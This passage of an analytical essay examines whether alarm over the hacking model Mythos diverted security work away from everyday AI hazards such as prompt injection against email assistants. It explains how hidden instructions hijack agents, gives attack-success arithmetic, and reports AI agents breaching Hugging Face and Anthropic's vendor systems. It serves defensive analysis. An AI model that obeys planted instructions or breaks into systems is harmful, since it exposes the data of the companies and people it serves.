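On 14 April, a week after the announcement, the SANS Institute (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP's generative AI project and a group called [un]prompted released *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, an emergency briefing for CISOs. It contained a risk register, 11 priority actions and a framework for briefing a board. More than 60 people contributed and more than 250 CISOs reviewed it, all in one weekend. The briefing used a lot of scarce expertise at short notice, but most of these people wouldn't otherwise have spent the weekend on work such as reviewing an email assistant's permissions. It also saves time for other CISOs, who can adapt it when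 their directors want answers quickly instead of writing their own.

Mike Maddison, chief executive of the security firm NCC Group, spent those same days talking to worried boards and chief executives. *Claude Mythos questions for your next board agenda* (Maddison, 2026) lists what they asked: where old code left them exposed, how to fix flaws faster, how to check the software they buy and build, and how to explain their defences to regulators and insurers. None of the questions is specifically about the company's own AI tools, though a company could bring up its email assistant under the question about bought software.

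By late May, directors could read more formal advice on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. In *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic’s Mythos*, Zukis and Webb tell boards to have management map hidden flaws to the parts of the business they threaten, check that repairs can keep up with discoveries, and plan for systems that withstand attack instead of just patching more. They compare the situation to medicine, where better scans caught diseases earlier but also led to overdiagnosis and overloaded clinics. They expect a similar excess of findings in security, so they want directors to ask how staff rank flaws and who decides to leave one unfixed.

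The advice is sensible for the threat it addresses. But if a board gives its CISO twenty minutes a quarter, those three items could easily fill the time. The email assistant would come up only if the CISO thought to mention it.

### What the recommended actions protect against

Bain & Company, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity advice, made the boldest spending recommendation, advising that many companies would need to raise security spending by up to two times their current levels or more. In Bain's 2025 survey, most companies planned increases of about 10% a year, a rate at which a budget takes just over seven years to double. The survey predates the Mythos announcement, so it does not reflect any later changes to those plans. Bain cites an average security budget of 0.69% of revenue, so a doubled budget would still be below 1.4%.

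The table sorts some of the actions these advisers recommended. The last two columns are judgements about how each action would work and do not come from the advisers.

| Action | Recommended by | Attacks on software flaws | Prompt injection and data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Bain & Company, Hamiel | Closes flaws before attackers use them | Little help against hidden instructions |
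| Triage, or deciding which flaws to fix first | Zukis and Webb, Hamiel | Saves repair time for the worst flaws | Little help |
| Simulated AI-driven attacks | Maddison | Show how an intruder could get in | Help if testers also attack the company's AI tools |
| Login checks that resist phishing | Bain & Company | Limit what an intruder can reach | Little help, since the assistant is already logged in |
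| Least privilege | Bain & Company | Limits how far an intruder gets | Limits what a tricked assistant can open |
| Inventory of software components | Hamiel | Shows which products contain a flawed part | Misses a chatbot that staff open in a browser |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | Bain & Company | Can reveal an intruder | Can reveal an assistant sending out contracts |
| Checks on suppliers | Bain & Company, Maddison | Find weak points outside the company | Help if the questions cover AI assistants |

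Patching and triage address only the new threat, because no patch removes prompt injection. A company can update every server it owns, and its email assistant will be just as likely to follow an instruction hidden in a sales pitch. Least privilege is the clearest example of a control that helps against both the new threat and everyday AI hazards. The remaining controls could help against both too, but mostly if somebody deliberately extends them to AI tools.

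Bain, Maddison, and Zukis and Webb don't mention prompt injection. That is reasonable, since they were writing about Mythos, but a team could follow all their recommendations without changing the assistant's access to the client contracts.

Bain's advice on staffing makes crowding out more likely. It recommends a permanent "AI threat war room" staffed by reassigning a company's own experts rather than by hiring. The experts' knowledge of the company's systems is a good reason to reassign them, but their hours in the war room are taken from their other work. Suppose a company moves three of its twelve security staff into the war room, and one of them was about to review what the assistant can open. In the earlier model, overlap would have to make up for the lost hours. It might if the war room spent most of its time restricting access, but almost certainly wouldn't if it scanned old code for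 flaws instead.

### What happened to budgets and projects

Security budgets were already growing before Mythos was announced on 7 April. In March, more than 80% of the security leaders BCG surveyed were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. On 6 April, Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reported on a benchmark survey that found security spending had risen from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in 2025, and more than half of respondents expected a larger budget in 2026. Budget growth after April therefore doesn't show that alarm about Mythos caused it.

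In July, IBM announced that a higher percentage of organizations planned to increase security spending after learning what frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, could do in cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *Frontier AI Threats Drive Companies to Boost Security Budgets*. This is fairly direct evidence that alarm raises intended spending. But IBM sells security products, and organizations that plan to spend more just after hearing about a threat may not do so once they review their budgets.

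Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* reports that by August, four months after the announcement, security leaders at many large companies had bigger budgets and their boards' support but were still debating what to buy and which controls to put first. Evan Peña of the security company Armadin said the number of products overwhelmed them. They were choosing among attack simulation tools, vulnerability discovery, penetration testing (paying experts to try to break in) and bug bounties (rewarding outsiders who report flaws). These are all ways to find weaknesses, and none of them by itself restricts an email assistant.

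The same article also has some evidence of spillover. Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks had heard from companies that were trying to decide what AI agents should have permission to do, how to log their actions and who should be accountable for them. A company that answers those questions will be better protected against prompt injection. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace said many teams were still at the earlier stage of defining what counts as an AI risk.

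This fits the earlier finding that money becomes available faster than skilled staff time. However, all the experts Axios quotes work for security companies, which may attribute a customer's delay to decision fatigue because they want to make a sale. Some of the delay may also be good judgement, since customers who rush may buy the wrong product.

A month later, Chris Schueler, chief executive of the security services firm Cyderes, gave a seemingly opposite account. He had spent three months asking every CISO he spoke to what budget they had received to secure AI. "Not one" reported any extra money, he said in an interview covered in *Cyderes CEO* (Alspach, 2026). Companies were investing heavily in AI and expecting the CISO to protect it out of the existing budget.

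Both accounts could be true, because they describe different spending. Axios wrote about money to defend against attackers who use AI, while Schueler asked about money to protect the company's own AI. If both are right, companies responded to the alarm by funding defences against something like Mythos, while protection for the email assistant had to compete for existing money. The alarm would then not have increased spending on protecting companies' own AI, but it would not necessarily have crowded that spending out. Schueler's evidence is informal, though, and he sells the services that a larger budget would buy.

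The best overall figures come from a survey by IANS and Artico Search, which found that security spending had risen by 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). A company that spends $10 million on security would add $500,000 instead of $400,000, and the extra $100,000 might not pay for one experienced engineer. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, treats overall funding as flat.

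A one-point difference is too small to interpret with much confidence. BCG put growth in 2025 at 12%, three times the IANS figure, so the results vary far more between surveys than from one year to the next. Many companies had also settled their 2026 budgets before April, so a large effect might not appear until 2027. Still, the survey shows nothing close to the doubling that Bain thought many companies needed.

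About seven in ten CISOs made AI their first priority for the new money. Jones names two areas of AI-related spending, automating security operations and strengthening identity and access management. The second could restrict the email assistant, if the company treats it as one of the identities it manages. But when the total budget barely grows and AI takes most of the increase, other security work is left with roughly the same funding as before, less whatever it loses to inflation.

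The strongest evidence of spillover comes from The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*. It reports that buyers at big companies had significantly raised planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. Such monitoring can catch someone pasting client records into a free chatbot, but it does almost nothing to stop an outsider from exploiting a flaw in Linux. If fear of AI hacking did lead companies to fund the monitoring, it helped them defend against a hazard that had little to do with Mythos.

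Claude Mythos may not be why companies planned to buy monitoring. They were also giving employees more AI tools throughout 2026, which is reason enough to buy it. Planning to buy monitoring is also only a first step. *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight* (Geller, 2026) notes that a vendor's November report still found shadow AI to be a persistent problem even as budgets grew.

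Some companies stopped projects instead of buying anything. Stopping an AI assistant before launch prevents it from leaking data. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports a survey in which three quarters of companies had halted AI projects over the past year because of safety and security concerns. But that period included months before the Mythos announcement, and the finding doesn't show how many of the decisions were related to it.

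Patch times would be a better measure than budgets of what security teams did. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations That Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* provides a baseline from January 2026. It found that most organizations that took more than a day to patch had suffered incidents involving known flaws. In the same survey, 82% couldn't see in real time what their AI systems were doing. Anthropic hadn't yet announced Mythos, so it can't have caused that lack of visibility. If the Alliance surveyed the same organizations again and found that they patched much faster but could see no more of what their AI was doing, that would be consistent with crowding out. If both had improved, spillover would be more plausible.

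### The dispute over distraction

Within two weeks, some practitioners were warning of distraction. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec had no doubt that Mythos was a real advance, but he complained that the coverage "pulls the conversation toward the most cinematic version of the future". In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026), he argues that criminals mostly get in through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed systems and flaws that already have a patch, and that a company preoccupied with zero-days will keep losing to them.

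Hamiel explains why attackers might not switch. They run a business, and Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 on the work that found the OpenBSD flaw and some lesser ones. A criminal who can get in by fooling an employee has no reason to spend that much. He also warns companies against panic-buying products labeled as AI, because they can end up with too many tools, some of which only half work. He adds that patching can also distract a team if it works through many minor flaws and gets to the serious ones late.

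The risk consultancy Control Risks was more concerned about directors. It warned against "Mythos panic" and recommended "calm acceleration", meaning speeding up existing work without reinventing the whole security programme. It reminded boards that the announcement was also market positioning by Anthropic, and advised them to let their CISO decide which parts mattered. Whether the email assistant is discussed again depends on how the CISO chooses to answer.

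The warnings need some qualification, because attacks on software flaws were common well before Mythos. Zukis and Webb cite Verizon's 2025 breach report, which found that attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches, up 34%, and through stolen credentials in 22%. These figures are consistent with Elze's view, since he counts known flaws among the boring problems. He also expects models like Mythos to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack on it. Patching faster is therefore the right response whether a company fears zero-days or known flaws it hasn't yet patched.

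Bain, by contrast, blames boards and executives for repeatedly choosing to put off security, and sees the new threat as a reason to finally fix the old problems. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended organizations. Snehal Antani of the security company Horizon3.ai likewise told Axios that companies should put more effort into fundamentals such as detecting intruders and fixing flaws.

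The two camps recommend much the same work but disagree about whether alarm gets companies to do it. Bain's position depends on urgency making boards pay, and there is reasonable evidence that some did. Elze and Hamiel expect frightened companies to discuss the wrong issues and buy the wrong things, and the confusion that Axios found in August roughly matches their prediction. Alarm may help raise money without helping companies choose the right controls, which would leave much of that choice to the CISO's judgement.

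Ordinary security work can also distract companies from everyday AI hazards, just as a dramatic new threat can. Elze's list of neglected problems includes ransomware, weak passwords and badly separated networks, but not prompt injection. A company could follow his advice, spend the quarter cleaning up accounts and old servers, and never check the email assistant.

### A correct response can still crowd things out

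Some of the shift toward patching was the right response to new information. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, which gave security teams good reason to change the plans they had made in January.

In the earlier made-up example, restricting the email assistant cut the company's expected losses by $800,000 a year, so postponing that work by three months costs about $200,000. If the team uses the same hours to patch flaws and prevents $500,000 of expected losses, the company's expected losses fall by a net $300,000. The alarm has still delayed protection against prompt injection, but the delay is reasonable. The company would be making a mistake if it left the assistant unrestricted for another year because the board now thinks of AI risk as something attackers do.

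It's hard to tell how often either of these happened, because there is no comparison group of companies that didn't hear the news. Later events also kept companies alarmed. Axios mentions OpenAI's release of similarly powerful models to vetted defenders, fears about capable models that anyone can download, and an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security leaders' spending in August was a response to these events as well as to the April announcement.

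Board calendars might offer a way around the problem. Companies usually set meeting dates months ahead, so those whose boards happened to meet in late April should otherwise resemble those whose boards didn't meet until June. A researcher with both groups' work records could check whether the first group postponed more reviews of AI tools in May. This would measure only the effect of a board discussing Mythos, not the effect of the whole alarm, but it would come much closer to showing how a frightened board changes a security team's schedule.

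Even a clean result would apply only to alarm about cyberattack, which may work differently from talk of human extinction. Mythos threatened something CISOs were already responsible for, and they could do useful things about it. That makes it easier for alarm to lead to funding and shared controls, but it also means that work on the new threat competes with work on everyday AI hazards for the same engineers. An article about extinction might take up part of a board meeting without changing what the security team does that week.

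## What AI developers defend against

Concern about extinction can change the everyday work of employees at AI developers. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 extinction statement, and their companies employ people to work on catastrophic risk. If catastrophic framing strongly crowds out everyday security, the effect should be easiest to find at these companies.

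AI developers are also much richer than most companies and can hire more security specialists. In the earlier model of crowding out, a developer can add far more staff hours than a hospital can. Good everyday security at a developer would therefore be weak evidence about everyday security at a hospital whose four security staff are worried about the same catastrophe.

### Which hazards have thresholds

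Each of the three developers publishes a safety framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Anthropic describes its own as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The table lists the main abilities for which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set thresholds.

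| Developer | Abilities with formal thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; greatly speeding up AI research |
| OpenAI | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons; cyberattack; improving AI itself |
| Google DeepMind | Helping to make weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

These thresholds are very high. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the 2018–2024 rate of progress. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

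None of the frameworks has a threshold for prompt injection or data exposure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as risk-relevant only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. A leak of client contracts is plausible and measurable, and it is irreversible once outsiders have read them. But the $4 million leak in the earlier hypothetical example is tens of thousands of times too small to count as severe.

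Prompt injection would fit badly with these thresholds even if it did more damage. The thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas prompt injection exploits a weakness in how it handles text, and a model can become more capable and harder to trick at the same time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' policies, most of which also rely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Leaving prompt injection out of such a policy is therefore not a sign of neglect.

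Developers mostly deal with everyday hazards through product security, privacy rules and routine model testing. Google DeepMind presents its framework as a complement to Google's wider safety practices. Executives alarmed about biological weapons may find it hard to take money from a separate product security team with its own budget. But everyday hazards may carry less weight inside the company. When an OpenAI model reaches the "High" level in biology or chemistry, the company has to add security controls, and also safeguards against misuse if it releases the model (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). The frameworks don't require a comparable response to a bad score on a prompt injection test.

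Catastrophic and everyday hazards aren't always distinct. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an ordinary intrusion caused by behaviour usually associated with catastrophic scenarios.

### What system cards measure on prompt injection

Developers report many of their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both cover prompt injection in a section on agent safety. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best (lowest) score yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

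A prompt injection test typically plants an attacker's instructions in the material an AI agent uses for a harmless task, such as summarizing an inbox. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent follows those instructions.

A low rate can still leave a company exposed, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

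1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an email assistant obeys 1% of hidden instructions, an attacker who sends ten such emails has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends a hundred has a 63% chance. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance after a hundred emails falls to about 10%. These figures are correct only if attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't. Repeating a failed trick may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than these figures suggest. A score for a single attempt is therefore hard to interpret without one for repeated attempts.

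*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, notes that Mythos 5.1's resistance to indirect prompt injection, the kind in the sales email, had improved. But Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. If work on catastrophic risk were depriving all everyday safety work of resources, prompt injection results would probably be getting worse too.

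This is decent evidence against the strongest form of crowding out, at least at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence of spillover, because Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to work on prompt injection. Few companies will let an agent read their email if strangers can control the agent. Resistance to prompt injection might also have improved faster if fewer researchers had been working on biological weapons risk. Gray Swan's benchmark makes it harder for a developer to choose an easy test, but the developer still decides which results to highlight.

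A model's score is also weak evidence about the security of the software around it. Many companies connect AI assistants to their other systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around this standard and bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Vendors had fixed the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed. An assistant that ignores every hidden instruction could still leak contracts through a faulty connection to the shared drive. Developers of the individual products have to fix many of these flaws, so the backlog doesn't show what Anthropic's own security team neglected.

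### Whether protecting model weights protects anyone's data

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers who fear catastrophic misuse have a strong reason to guard the weights. Some of the same security measures could protect customer and staff records.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of security measures it planned for more dangerous models, though it already had many of these measures in place. Only four of the 17 entries mention model weights. The rest include familiar controls such as patching, logging and access limits, but none mentions customer or staff records as something to protect. The table gives some examples, and its last two columns are judgements about how each would work.

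| Planned measure | Protection for weights | Protection for customer and staff data |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions based on each person's role | Limit who can reach research systems | Help if they also cover sales and HR systems |
| Inventory of software used to develop and deploy models | Reveals risky components | Little help with unrelated business tools |
| Automatic updates on staff computers | Close routes into research systems | Close routes to email and documents |
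| Central logs and alerts | Reveal an intruder near the weights | Help if business systems send in their logs |
| Approval by several people before anyone opens the weights | Stops a thief with one stolen account | Little help |
| Fake weights as bait | Reveal someone trying to steal a model | Reveal only intruders who take the bait |

The overlap looks large on paper, as it did for the terrorism grants before Hurricane Katrina, but in practice it depends on which systems the developer's defenses cover. The planned inventory covers components "used in development and deployment", which could easily leave out a program for scheduling job interviews. A team under pressure to protect the weights might put off the extra hours needed to add every business tool.

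A safeguard against catastrophe can make data exposure worse. Anthropic's 2024 plans included classifiers (models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers for signs of weapons work) and slower checks that run afterwards. Checks like these may catch more if the developer keeps conversations for longer, since someone could spread a dangerous project over several weeks. But stored conversations can leak. In April 2026, Anthropic reported completing an internal study of how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

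Anthropic later introduced a system for business customers that tries to avoid this trade-off. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a combination of zero data retention and automated monitoring for misuse. A developer concerned only with catastrophe would have little reason to offer zero retention, but customers have a reason to demand it, so commercial pressure may be protecting their data here as well.

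### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded only months earlier, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went through other vendors' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find.

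According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the researchers never reached customers' conversations with Claude, Claude's answers, source code or model weights.

However, business contact details for some customers and partners were accessible, along with basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it.

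Cathedral called the intrusion a warning to American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced organizations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

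They also emphasize different parts of the test. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the vendors' products. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. If so, monitoring helped protect business data as well as weights, but only after the agents had got in.

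Both companies had reasons to tell the story their way. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, and a famous victim helps it sell them. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which it did in November.

### Why the intrusion can't show neglect

Anthropic's model weights, its most dangerous asset, stayed safe while outsiders reached salary records and customer contacts. This looks a lot like crowding out, but the same pattern would appear at a company that had weighed its risks sensibly. Such a company would protect the weights most heavily and accept a higher chance of losing a contact list, so almost any successful intrusion would start with something less important.

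How much the incident should change anyone's mind about whether Anthropic neglected its business software depends on how other companies would have fared against the same agents. Suppose Cathedral's agents would break into 90% of companies that neglect their business software and 80% of those that maintain it properly. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that Anthropic was neglectful should then raise that estimate only to about 53%. If the agents would break into just 20% of careful companies, the estimate should rise to about 82%. These figures are invented, and there is no good way to choose between them because nobody has published results from the same agents on a comparable group of companies.

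Alex Stamos, the CISO of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better. He also said that connections to third-party applications are a hard problem for companies in general. Security leaders in PwC's 2026 survey often felt unprepared for breaches at suppliers too. Stamos's criticism suggests that Anthropic made a real mistake, but since other companies struggle with similar problems, there is less need to explain it by an unusual preoccupation with catastrophe.

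Even proof that Anthropic was careless wouldn't show that catastrophic framing crowded out vendor reviews. Anthropic might have been slow to review its vendors because it was growing quickly, because nobody was clearly responsible for the reviews, or because the vendors hid their flaws. An investigator would need to find something like a planned review of the HR software that managers postponed so the same engineers could work on protecting model weights.

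### What outsiders can't see

AI developers' staffing records are internal. A developer's published framework can show which dangers it has promised to watch, and a system card can show how a model did on a test, but neither shows how many engineers protect the model weights, how many check business software, or whether one group borrows people from the other.

Much of the published material also depends on developers' own accounts. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency that Anthropic's new risk reports and safety roadmaps add, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Both assessments concern catastrophic risk, where these developers have published detailed commitments.

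As with the response to Mythos, repair times would be more useful than spending totals, since a developer might spend ten times as much on securing its weights as on securing business software and still protect both well. If serious flaws in sales and HR software took two weeks to fix before a developer tightened security around its weights and six weeks afterwards, while the number of flaws stayed about the same, that would be a sign that work on the weights had crowded out other security work. If repair times fell because the same team now patched everything automatically, a programme started for fear of model theft would also have benefited staff and customers.
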